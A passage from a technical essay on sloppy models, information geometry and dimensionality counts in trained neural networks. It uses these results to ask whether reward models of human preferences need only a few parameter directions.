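Decaying exponentials meet these conditions. Expanded around *t* = 1, the curve e<sup>−θ*t*</sup> has coefficients of size e<sup>−θ</sup>θ<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. These are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution, so none can exceed 1, however fast the decay. The average of a million exponentials with different rates therefore stays within 0.002 of a ten-coefficient polynomial at all times between 0.5 and 1.5. The guarantee weakens quickly as the range widens. For times between 0.1 and 1.9 (*T* = 0.9), guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 80 coefficients.

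This limits the number of directions that matter, but it doesn't yet explain why some of the ten matter so much more than others. For that, take just three coefficients and read the curve at times −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The Vandermonde matrix, whose entries are powers of the measurement times, turns coefficients into predictions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y(-0.5)\\ y(0)\\ y(0.5)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&0.25\\1&0&0\\1&0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_0\\a_1\\a_2\end{pmatrix}$$

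Raising *a*₀ lifts all three readings equally. Raising *a*₁ tilts the curve and moves the outer readings half as far. Raising *a*₂ bends the curve and moves the outer readings a quarter as far, which partly resembles the effect of raising *a*₀. The possible coefficients form a cube, which the matrix scales by factors of 1.76, 0.71 and 0.20 in three perpendicular directions, turning it into a skewed slab. For ten coefficients and ten evenly spaced times over the same range, the matrix shrinks the cube's volume to about 2 × 10⁻²² of its original size. The model manifold must lie inside the resulting region, to within the truncation error.

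In *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models*, Quinn, Wilber and colleagues (2018) prove a sharper result with a different family of polynomials. The bound on the *j*th width falls in proportion to ρ<sup>−*j*</sup>, where ρ is larger for smoother models. They tested it on a sum of 11 exponentials and on models of the speed of an enzyme reaction and the course of an epidemic. A single ellipsoid enclosed all three manifolds. Its widths shrank by a factor of nearly four from each dimension to the next, and the manifolds' widths shrank at about the same rate.

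These results are upper bounds on the manifold's widths. They don't guarantee that the widths are evenly spaced or that any particular parameter is sloppy. The proofs also assume that the model predicts numbers with Gaussian noise. Researchers have observed hyperribbons in other probabilistic models, such as the Ising model of magnets, but have not proved that they must occur there.

### Looking for a smooth control in preference data

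The theory would support the claim that human values are low-dimensional if preference comparisons had a variable that played the role of time. A single family of questions can have one. In the loan example, an experimenter could vary the sum the friend wants from £5 to £5,000 and record how often raters prefer the honest refusal. That frequency probably changes smoothly with the sum, so the possible curves would form a thin surface.

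Even then, the proof needs a limit on how sharply any allowed model's predictions can change. Suppose the score gap rises in proportion to the control and the choice probability is 50% at the middle of the range. With *T* = 0.5, the Taylor coefficients stay below 1 only if the probability stays between about 17% and about 83% across the range. The 2018 version allows steeper curves but gives a slower decay in the widths, and it can't handle a jump. Some human judgements do jump. For example, a rater may approve of a cocktail recipe for an 18-year-old and object to the same recipe for a 17-year-old.

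A more serious difficulty is that ordinary comparisons differ in many respects at once, and every extra control adds coefficients. A polynomial of total degree below ten has 10 coefficients for one control, 55 for two and 92,378 for ten. For a thousand controls, about the number of entries in a modest embedding, it has roughly 3 × 10²¹. The proof still holds, but it no longer implies that a few directions are enough.

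People's choices may depend smoothly on only a few features of a text, but assuming this comes close to assuming what the theory was supposed to establish. Researchers will have to measure preference data to find out whether they form a hyperribbon.

### Removing a parameter at the edge

Because the edges of a manifold are simpler models, a modeller can simplify a sloppy model by moving to the nearest edge. The manifold boundary approximation method, or MBAM, does this one parameter at a time. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, describes it in four steps, shown here on the exponentials:

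1. Calculate the Fisher matrix at the best fit and take the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. For rates of 1 and 1.2, this is the sloppy direction (0.63, −0.78), which brings the rates together.
2. Follow the geodesic in that direction until the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero. This happens at the fold: once the rates are equal, raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on the signal, to first order.
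3. Work out which limit the edge represents, and write down the model in that limit. A shared rate θ gives *y*(*t*) = 2e<sup>−θ*t*</sup>.
4. Refit the smaller model to the predictions of the larger one. The best shared rate is 1.095.

The path in step 2 follows a differential equation. If predictions are in units of the noise and *A*ₘ is the second derivative of prediction *m* in the direction of travel, then

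$$\frac{d^2\theta_i}{d\tau^2}=-\sum_j (g^{-1})_{ij}\sum_m \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial\theta_j}\,A_m$$

The right-hand side cancels any bending within the surface, so the path bends only where the surface itself does. The result for the exponentials is hard to tell from the original:

| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 1 and 1.2 | 1.155 | 0.669 | 0.226 |
| Shared rate of 1.095 | 1.157 | 0.669 | 0.224 |

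With a noise of 0.01, the predictions have moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation in total. Going the other way and deleting the faster substance would have moved them by about 43 standard deviations, so the modeller's choice of edge matters.

The next round starts from the one-parameter model, whose manifold is a curve with two ends, one where the signal is always 2 and one where it is always 0. Even the nearer end is more than 130 standard deviations away, so the procedure should stop at one parameter. If the noise were 0.001, though, the first removal would have moved the predictions by 2.7 standard deviations, and the experimenter would have reason to keep both rates.

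### From 48 parameters to 12

Transtrum and colleagues report that MBAM reduced the growth-factor signalling model from 48 unknown rates to 12 parameters, and from 29 differential equations to 6. The reduced model fits the same data and makes the same predictions as the original, but is no longer sloppy. Each new parameter is an explicit combination of old ones. For example, one is the product of four of the original constants divided by the product of three others. A biologist can tell from this combination which changes in the cell would cancel out.

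The number 12 is specific to those predictions and isn't a fixed property of the cell. In *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, Transtrum and Qiu (2016) reduced the same 48-parameter model to describe only how the system adapts, meaning how it responds to a signal and then settles back. They needed just one parameter, the ratio between the system's response time and its recovery time.

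The reduced model can also depend on the starting fit. *A CRISP approach to QSP* (DeTal, Anderson and Transtrum, 2025) fitted a 45-parameter model of SHIV, a laboratory virus related to HIV, to data from monkeys that had received antibodies. For a monkey that responded to treatment, the reduced model kept immune-cell exhaustion and dropped the dormant infected cells. For a monkey that did not respond, the reductions kept the dormant cells and treated exhaustion as constant. A model that covers both animals needs both mechanisms. People may differ in the same way, so that modeling one person's choices takes few directions but modeling everyone's takes many more.

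In *Ion channel model reduction using manifold boundaries*, Whittaker, Wang and colleagues (2022) used MBAM to simplify a 15-parameter model of a potassium channel in the heart. They removed eight parameters before the error in the predicted current passed their limit. To see whether this made the parameters easier to determine, they fitted the models to measured currents, starting from 50 different guesses. Many parameters varied by several powers of ten among the 30 best fits of the full model, whereas the 30 best fits agreed closely after six parameters had been removed.

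### An edge in the toy reward model

A reward model can also lie near an edge, as the four pairs of responses used earlier to explain PCA show. With weights of 2 and 1, the model is nearly certain about the two easy pairs, and its predictions for the two trade-offs depend only on the difference between the weights. Raising both weights by the same amount therefore hardly changes any prediction.

That is the sloppy direction, and following it sends both weights to infinity while their difference stays at 1. At the edge, the model predicts the easy choices with certainty, and its loan prediction is still 73%. The only remaining parameter is the trade-off between honesty and warmth. With one judgement per pair, the edge is 0.03 standard deviations away. Raters would have to judge every pair about 1,000 times before the full and reduced models differed by one standard deviation.

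It would be natural to conclude that this model's surface is thin, but it isn't. For a choice between two options, the distance from a probability of 0 to a probability of 1 is

$$\int_0^1\frac{dp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\pi$$

The two easy pairs always move together, so the surface is √2 × π, or about 4.4, wide in their direction. The trade-offs give the same width in the other direction, so the surface is a square. The weights (2, 1) happen to lie very close to one of its sides. A rater who disliked honesty and warmth as strongly as this one likes them would be near the opposite side.

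*From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for formulas that software has fitted to data. The sensitivity of the predictions to a parameter combination is a separate property from how close the fit lies to a simplifying limit. The two are easy to confuse in preference data. Nearly everyone prefers a response that is better in every way, so a reward model fitted to such choices lies close to such a limit and seems to need fewer directions. A model that also had to describe an agent with hostile values would need the missing direction.

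### What PCA leaves out

PCA on many of a model's predictions can show that they lie near a flat sheet of few dimensions. If they lie on a curved surface, PCA needs more directions than the surface has dimensions. The shared-rate model 2e<sup>−θ*t*</sup> has one parameter, but its predictions trace an arc, and at the fitted rate the arc is 0.66 away from the straight line between its ends. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, that distance is 66 standard deviations, so PCA would need at least two directions to describe this one-parameter model.

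PCA also returns directions rather than a model. Its leading component for the signalling network would mix the predicted amounts of many proteins, without an equation for predicting how a drug would change them. MBAM gives a smaller set of equations and a record of the assumptions behind each simplification. If a reduced model later fails, the modeller can go back to the step that removed the missing mechanism.

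### Why MBAM has not reached language models

MBAM removes one parameter per round and calculates the Fisher matrix many times in each round. Transtrum reported success on differential-equation models with hundreds of parameters. For a language model with a billion weights, the full matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries and occupy about 4 million terabytes. The method would have to repeat the calculation for each weight it removed. Shortcuts exist for some models. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) finds edges and limits on their distances without following geodesics, but it relies on the known split between fast and slow processes in a power-system model.

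A person usually has to recognise the limit at the edge and do the algebra. Guidetti and colleagues have automated a related procedure for short formulas. Their program tries setting a parameter to zero or infinity, or setting two parameters equal, and keeps the change only if the simplified formula still predicts held-out data about as well. Nobody has a comparable list of limits for the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

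Applying MBAM to neural networks raises two problems that more computing power would not solve. Many networks contain exact symmetries, where different weights give identical outputs, and the Fisher matrix can't be inverted until these are removed. The second problem is that the most familiar way to simplify a network is to delete a connection, which sets a weight to zero. Because weights can be positive or negative, zero generally lies in the interior of the surface, and MBAM finds simpler models only at the boundary.

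Some surfaces have no edges. Transtrum's simplest example is a linear model fitted by least squares, whose manifold is an infinite flat plane. A reward head has the same problem if the predictions of interest are its scores, which can grow without limit, but not if they are choices, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

A reward head that predicts choices is a log-linear model if the language model beneath it is held fixed. Transtrum shows that log-linear models always have the edges MBAM needs, and he expects the method to be straightforward to automate for them. A head is also more realistic to try the method on, because it usually has thousands of weights instead of billions. Reducing the head would not simplify the layers beneath it.

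## How low-dimensional trained neural networks are

MBAM is impractical for a large network because it works on the weights. A network's predictions are much easier to study. Researchers can show thousands of networks the same images, record the probabilities each one gives, and count the directions in which those probabilities vary. For image classifiers there are very few, although this is partly due to how the directions are counted and partly due to how training works.

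### Comparing whole sets of predictions

An image classifier gives each picture a probability for every class. Together, the probabilities for all the pictures place the network at a single point in a very high-dimensional space, whatever its design or number of weights. *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2024) maps more than 150,000 such points using intensive PCA, which needs only the distances between them. The group includes Transtrum and Sethna, who had earlier worked on sloppy models in biology.

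For two networks *u* and *v* that have both seen the same *N* pictures, the distance is

$$d(u,v)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

The inner sum runs over the classes and measures how much the two predictions for one picture overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no class in common. Some other distances multiply the overlaps instead of averaging their logarithms, which makes them less useful when there are many pictures. If two networks overlap by 0.99 on each of 50,000 pictures, the product is about 10⁻²¹⁸, which is almost the same as no overlap. The formula above gives a distance of 0.01.

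The method then centres the table of distances by subtracting the row average and the column average from each entry, adding back the overall average, and multiplying the result by −½. If the entries were squared distances in ordinary space, this would turn them into inner products between positions measured from the centre of the cloud. The eigenvectors of the new table would then give the usual PCA axes, and the eigenvalues would measure how far the points spread along each axis.

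These distances don't quite fit into ordinary space, so some eigenvalues come out negative. Take one picture, two classes (frog and truck) and three networks. Network A gives frog a probability of 99%, B gives it 50% and C gives it 1%. The distance between A and C is 1.614, and B is 0.256 from each of them. Read as squared distances, these put A and C 1.27 apart and B only 0.51 from both, which is impossible, since even the midpoint between A and C is 0.64 from each. Intensive PCA puts B at the midpoint and then moves it along a second axis whose squares count as negative:

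$$0.404-0.148=0.256$$

Special relativity treats time in the same way, so Mao and colleagues call such axes time-like. With all the axes included, the map reproduces every distance exactly.

### 151,407 saved models

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training. The researchers trained 2,296 configurations, combining six network designs of between 300,000 and 44 million weights with different optimisers, batch sizes, forms of regularisation and random starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training and had 151,407 saved models after removing some faulty runs. Each model assigns ten class probabilities to each picture. These sum to one, so only nine are independent, and each model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

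A much smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, used 792 saved models. Mao and colleagues measured how well a few axes preserve the distances with a quantity called explained stress:

| | Three directions | Fifty directions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training pictures | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test pictures | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training pictures | 84% | 96% |

Networks as different as a plain fully connected network and a vision transformer moved through nearly the same thin region during training. Architecture still affected the path most, followed by the choice of optimiser. A large residual network followed the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of updates.

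Most networks start near the same point, where every class has a probability of 10%, which could explain why their paths look alike. To test this, the researchers first fitted some networks to random labels and then trained them on the true ones. These runs began in very different places, but their paths quickly merged and approached the true labels along the same surface.

Mao and colleagues rebuilt the map from just four points: the uniform guess, the true labels, and two averages, one of networks about 20% of the way from the guess to the labels and one of networks about 80% of the way. For models near the main path, the new map preserved distances about as well as the first eight axes of the original. They attribute this to all the networks learning the same easy pictures first and the same confusing ones last. If so, the three leading directions describe a shared order of learning, not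 what a network has to know to tell a frog from a truck, which could be far more complicated.

The low dimensionality also applies only to the predictions. A few components could not account for the weights of one configuration trained from several random starts, and the share of variance in the top components fell in proportion to the number of starts.

### What explained stress plays down

For a map with *d* axes and eigenvalues Λ, explained stress is

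$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\Lambda_k^2}{\sum_{k}\Lambda_k^2}}$$

Ordinary explained variance adds up the eigenvalues themselves, whereas this formula squares them first and then takes a square root, which only partly undoes the effect of squaring. The two measures nearly agree for the eigenvalues 9 and 1 from the honesty and warmth example, where the first direction explains 90% of the variance and 89% of the stress. They differ more when there are many small eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is 100 and a hundred others are 1 each, the first direction explains 50% of the variance but 90% of the stress.

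So the 98% figure is weaker than it sounds. It means that the squares of the eigenvalues beyond the fiftieth add up to 0.04% of the sum of all the squares. There can be about 151,000 of those eigenvalues, and if they were all equal, their sum without squaring would be larger than that of the top fifty. The real eigenvalues decrease over a wide range, so nothing this extreme happens, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

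The distance also hides rare disagreements, because it averages over pictures. Suppose two networks agree on 49,950 pictures and disagree on the other 50 as sharply as A and C did about the frog. The distance between them is 0.0016, compared with 1.15 from the uniform guess to the true labels. This is appropriate for most purposes in image recognition, but with values, the 50 exceptions could be the cases people care about most.

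### A random walk also looks low-dimensional

PCA can find a few dominant directions in a path that has no structure at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens when every step of a path goes in a random direction. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the *k*th eigenvalue is close to *n*²/(π²*k*²) for a long walk of *n* steps. Since the sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is π²/6, component *k* has a share of the variance equal to

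$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first principal component explains 61% of the variance, the first three explain 83%, and the first twelve explain 95%. Each position on the path is the previous one plus a small step, so slow movements account for most of the variation, and the leading components are cosine waves in time.

The same walk has an explained stress of 92% in three directions and more than 99.8% in fifty. Both figures are higher than those for Mao and colleagues' networks.

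Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also applied PCA to the weights of a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 and of a network with about 25 million weights trained on ImageNet. The variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with drift. So a plot showing that one training run stays near a plane is almost no evidence of simplicity.

The 2024 result is stronger than that because it compares many runs. Independent random walks in a high-dimensional space head in nearly perpendicular directions, so with 2,296 of them, the top three directions would together hold only about 0.1% of the variance. The networks' weights behave somewhat like this, which is why more random starts spread their variance across more directions, but the networks' predictions do not. Some of the agreement between runs is still automatic, because every successful run begins near the uniform guess and ends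 near the same labels, and so shares at least one long direction with the others.

### Why the predictions stay thin

The smoothness argument for thin surfaces assumes that a model's predictions cannot vary sharply. But a big enough network can produce almost any predictions, including a perfect fit to random labels. The set of everything it *could* predict therefore fills the space of possible predictions, and only the part reached during training is thin. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) conclude that the thinness must come from the task. They support this with linear models, which they can solve exactly and whose training paths on CIFAR-10 are quite similar to those of deep networks.

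Let each row of a matrix *X* be one input, let *w* be the weights and let *y* be the list of correct answers. The errors are *r* = *Xw* − *y*. Gradient descent with step size α on the average squared error (halved, by convention) changes the weights by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\alpha}{n}X^{\top}r_t$$

where *n* is the number of inputs. Multiplying both sides by *X* and subtracting *y* turns this into a rule for the errors alone:

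$$r_{t+1}=(I-\alpha K)\,r_t,\qquad K=\frac{XX^{\top}}{n}$$

*K* records how similar each pair of inputs is. Along an eigenvector of *K* with eigenvalue λ, every step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ. For a step size of 0.5 and four eigenvalues that each fall by a factor of ten, this leaves the following share of the original error:

| Eigenvalue | After 20 steps | After 200 steps | After 2,000 steps |
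|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Training ten times as long lets the model learn along roughly one more direction. At any moment, training is finished along some directions and has barely begun along others.

The first of the theory's three controls is how fast these eigenvalues decay. Mao and colleagues call data sloppy if the eigenvalues of the input correlations are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They show this pattern in CIFAR-10 pixels, embeddings of Wikipedia text and recordings of birds.

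How low-dimensional the training runs look also depends on the size of the target relative to the initial weights. The errors start at *Xw*₀ − *y*, where the target *y* is the same in every run but the random initial weights *w*₀ differ. If the initial weights are small, the errors in all the runs start near −*y* and follow almost the same path, whereas large initial weights spread the starting points widely. In the PCA of many runs, the shared target mostly determines the large eigenvalues and the random starts determine the tail.

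The last control is the number of training steps, since longer training gives the random starts time to add variation in more directions. Mao and colleagues plotted how many dimensions capture 95% of the variance under different settings. When the true weights are at least about nine times the size of the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions are enough across a large range of settings. With large initial weights and slowly decaying inputs, the paths are high-dimensional however long training lasts. The 2025 paper places the group's earlier networks that started very far from the usual point in this kind of regime. By contrast, the 2024 paper had reported that networks trained on artificial data from ten different starting points, including unusual ones, still had 85% of the stress in ten directions, and it called that low-dimensional.

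Calling this low dimensionality an effect of the "task" is slightly misleading, because two of the three factors that control it are largely choices about training, and the third concerns the inputs, not the labels. The theory's bound on the target's contribution holds for *any* list of answers *y*, even a random one. If the largest eigenvalue of *K* is 1,000 times the smallest, the eigenvalues of that contribution lie under a curve that falls by a factor of three for every two dimensions. In the linear model, a low-dimensional training path is therefore no evidence that the labels follow a simple rule. Text embeddings are sloppy too, so a reward model might follow a low-dimensional path through training whether or not human preferences are simple.

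### Sensitivity to the weights

A different measurement does depend on the labels. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) calculated the Fisher spectrum of a 20-layer network with about 270,000 weights that classified every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly. They were mainly interested in biology, where they argue that eyes, embryos and nerve circuits can perform almost optimally while their components vary a great deal, and they used the network as a controlled test case.

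Its full Fisher matrix has about 73 billion entries, but a much smaller matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For a sample of pictures, the Fisher matrix has the form *AA*ᵀ, where each column of *A* describes how one log probability responds to all the weights. The smaller matrix is *A*ᵀ*A*. With 1,500 pictures and ten classes, it has only 15,000 rows, and the spectrum had stabilized by that size.

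About ten directions, one for each class, were much stiffer than the rest. The remaining eigenvalues formed a long tail across many thousands of dimensions, spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. This is the pattern of a sloppy model, and it emerged during training as moderate eigenvalues became rarer and the tail of tiny ones grew.

Bauer and colleagues then shuffled the labels, giving each picture a random class. The network could still fit all of them, but the spectrum changed in the opposite direction, with moderate and large eigenvalues becoming more common and the smallest rarer. This is a useful null comparison because the network design, the pictures and the final accuracy were the same. The difference must therefore come from the relation between pictures and labels. Memorising arbitrary labels seems to need many more weight combinations than learning real ones.

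The ten stiff directions are less informative. Earlier studies also found as many stiff directions as classes, which suggests that the gap reflects the number of possible answers. A network that chooses between two responses might have one or two very stiff directions regardless of what it had learned about people.

It is also unclear how fast the rest of the spectrum falls. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, studied the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training error. The Hessian equals the Fisher matrix when a network fits its data perfectly. In small trained image networks, the eigenvalue of rank *k* was roughly proportional to 1/*k*, apart from about ten outliers. Untrained networks did not follow this law.

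A 1/*k* law falls much more slowly than a classic sloppy spectrum. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the largest four make up more than 90% of the total. If 6,000 eigenvalues follow 1/*k*, the largest ten make up 32% of the total, and it takes about 2,400 to reach 90%. In the signalling model, making measurements ten times as precise lifted only about six more directions above a fixed threshold, whereas under a 1/*k* law it would multiply the number above the threshold by 100. The two studies may describe different parts of the spectrum, since Xie and colleagues concentrated on roughly the largest thousand eigenvalues and Bauer and colleagues found even spacing in the tail. In that case, the number of directions just below the stiffest ones could be large.

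### Spectra of language models

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectra of language models with up to 120 billion weights. These Hessians are too large to write out, so they moved the weights slightly forward and backward along a chosen direction and compared the gradients at the two points. Repeating this along a series of directions gives the approximate shape of the spectrum.

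The shape of the spectrum is still known only roughly. In a model with 160 million weights, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly only when the weights were moved by certain amounts. With much smaller or larger movements, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. For the 120-billion-weight model, the researchers could run only ten repetitions on short passages of text, which is far too few to show how the small eigenvalues are spaced. They also found that the Hessian had large negative eigenvalues, which a Fisher matrix never has, so the Hessian can't be used in place of the Fisher matrix here.

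Other researchers save effort by treating each layer separately. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, does this for a 7-billion-weight model tuned on mathematics and reports eigenvalues that stay below a power-law curve. But when Granziol and Juarev tested this approach on a smaller model, leaving out the links between layers caused an average error of 94%. The power law may therefore describe the separate layers better than it describes the whole model.

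The clearest results concern activations instead of weights. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured how much the probabilities of the next word change when a model's internal state moves. In models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, the eigenvalues again fell roughly as 1/*k*, at least from the second to the eightieth. Picozzi defines effective dimension as a soft count at a stated resolution α:

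$$N(\alpha)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\alpha}$$

An eigenvalue far above α adds almost 1 to the count, and one far below it adds almost nothing. If a thousand eigenvalues followed 1/*k* exactly, the count would be about 6 at a resolution of 1, 46 at 0.1 and 239 at 0.01.

Picozzi predicted much of the spectrum, typically to within a factor of about 1.2, from the probabilities of possible next words and the vectors the output layer assigns to them. The slow decay therefore seems to come largely from the statistics of language, where a few continuations are likely and a great many are possible, and it need not have anything to do with values.

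The count also depends on the layer. *FishBack* (2026), which presents a method for steering language models, reports an effective rank for GPT-2 Small, whose internal states have 768 entries. This measure is based on entropy, so it isn't directly comparable with Picozzi's. The rank is about 130 (17% of 768) at layer 11, close to the output, and about 18 (2.4%) at layer 3. For models with 8 billion weights it is about 4, but that calculation included only the top 50 directions.

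As in the image experiments, Picozzi did find that separately trained networks are more alike in their predictions than in their internal states. For each of ten language models of different designs, Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by how much the model's next-word predictions differed between the two texts. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with only 0.62 for rankings based on internal states.

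### From image labels to preferences

Predictions are a good basis for comparing reward models because intensive PCA works on networks of any design, as long as they are evaluated on the same inputs. The results for image classifiers also make it plausible that reward models trained on the same comparisons would learn them in a similar order.

These results are much weaker evidence about choices outside the training data. Among the well-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the final distance to the true labels was at most 0.02 on the training images but as much as 0.58 on the test images, where networks with different designs made different kinds of mistakes. Networks can give nearly identical outputs on their training data and still differ on new cases. Reward models constantly have to score new cases, because people keep asking for things that no rater has judged.

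Mao and colleagues also kept the true labels fixed while varying almost everything about the image classifiers, so their count doesn't measure how many directions *different* sets of labels would need. This hardly matters for CIFAR-10, because almost everyone agrees on what each picture shows. But the two raters in the loan example usually pick opposite replies, so networks trained on each rater's choices would move towards different answers.

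## Experiments that train or disturb only a few weight directions

Researchers can count the weight directions that a task needs by restricting training to a small part of a network's weight space and checking how well the network still learns. The counts are often tiny. One language model improved a great deal at mathematics when training could adjust only 13 numbers. But the count depends heavily on what the model could already do, so it is a poor guide to the task's complexity.

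### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, took a network with *D* weights and starting values θ₀ and trained it under the rule

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

Here *P* is a fixed table of random numbers with *D* rows and *d* columns, and *z* is a list of *d* numbers, the only ones that training can change. Changing one entry of *z* moves all the weights in a fixed random direction. With *d* = 1, the weights can only move along a line. The researchers raised *d* until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and called that value the intrinsic dimension.

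For a network with 199,210 weights that recognised handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was about 750. In three dimensions, a random line will almost surely miss another line but will normally hit a plane. Similarly, if the good settings of the weights form a flat region with *s* dimensions, a random *d*-dimensional subspace normally meets it once *s* + *d* reaches *D*, the total number of weights. An intrinsic dimension of 750 therefore suggests that good solutions leave more than 198,000 directions free, like the sloppy directions of the signalling model. When the researchers shuffled the digits' labels, a larger network needed about 190,000 directions to memorise them, which fits the later finding by Bauer and colleagues that random labels make a network less sloppy.

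*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer, 2021) applied the method to pretrained language models. A model with about 355 million weights needed only about 200 trained numbers to reach the 90% mark on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models generally needed fewer trained numbers, and longer pretraining also reduced the count.

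The 90% mark is more lenient than it sounds. About two thirds of the sentence pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answers yes is right about 67% of the time. If full training reaches 90% accuracy, the mark is 81%, which is only about 60% of the way from 67% to 90%. Preference comparisons have the same problem, since random guessing gets 50% and the mark is 67.5% if a fully trained reward model predicts 75% of choices.

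### Thirteen trained numbers

The usual way to restrict fine-tuning today is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-1 matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so all its outputs lie along one line. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights.

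Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower. Their method changes a weight matrix *W* to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the two strongest directions of the existing matrix, and each *P*ᵢ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers *v*ᵢ, and many layers can share them. Training can therefore only recombine directions that the pretrained network already uses heavily.

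The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, and school-level word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when its final answer was right. In supervised training, it imitated given solutions word by word.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
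| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more capacity than reinforcement learning because the model has to absorb every detail of the given solutions, relevant or not, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

Some of the 15-point gain probably came from adapting to the format of the test rather than from getting better at mathematics. In a second set-up, with different prompts and harder training problems, the same model already scored 88.2% on the school-level problems before training, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The harder tests are better evidence of improvement in mathematics. The average score over six tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 when all 7.6 billion weights could change.

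### Distance from the starting point

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, about as much as five English words, which is too little space to explain arithmetic. Almost all of the model's knowledge of arithmetic must therefore be in the 15 gigabytes of pretrained weights, and training the 13 numbers gets the model to use it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may only change the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

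A simple geometric case shows how the count can change while the task stays the same. Suppose the good settings of the weights fill a ball of radius *r*, whose centre is a distance ℓ from the starting point. A random subspace with *d* of the *D* dimensions covers, on average, a share *d*/*D* of the squared distance to the centre. Training can then get within ℓ√(1 − *d*/*D*) of the centre, and it succeeds if

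$$\frac{d}{D}\ge 1-\frac{r^2}{\ell^2}$$

If the good region is a ball and training starts at twice the ball's radius from its center, training needs three quarters of all the dimensions. For the same ball, it needs 2% if it starts at 1.01 times the radius, and none if it starts inside. Real networks need far fewer dimensions because their good regions stretch much further along sloppy directions, but the number still depends on where training starts.

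The measurements are consistent with this. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a model for longer, the count fell for a sentence-comparison task, even though the task itself had not become simpler. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same score, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

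In the loan example, a reward head with weights of 1 on honesty and 2 on warmth can become one with weights of 2 and 1 by moving in a single direction. That direction does not encode how to tell an honest message from a dishonest one. If alignment training needed only a few directions, that would therefore be compatible with Yudkowsky's view that no short program specifies human values, since the full program would include the pretrained weights. The finding would still be useful, because a developer needs less data to find a few directions than to find millions. But Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they caution that their result may not hold in other fields.

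### Updates that are sparse but nearly full-rank

Training that can succeed in a few directions may still use many when nothing restricts it. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. They count direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, as reinforcement learning. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, but in the four models whose ranks they report, the average rank of the updates was more than 99% of the maximum.

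These two findings are compatible, as a pair of small updates shows:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0&0\\0&0&-0.1\\0&0.3&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

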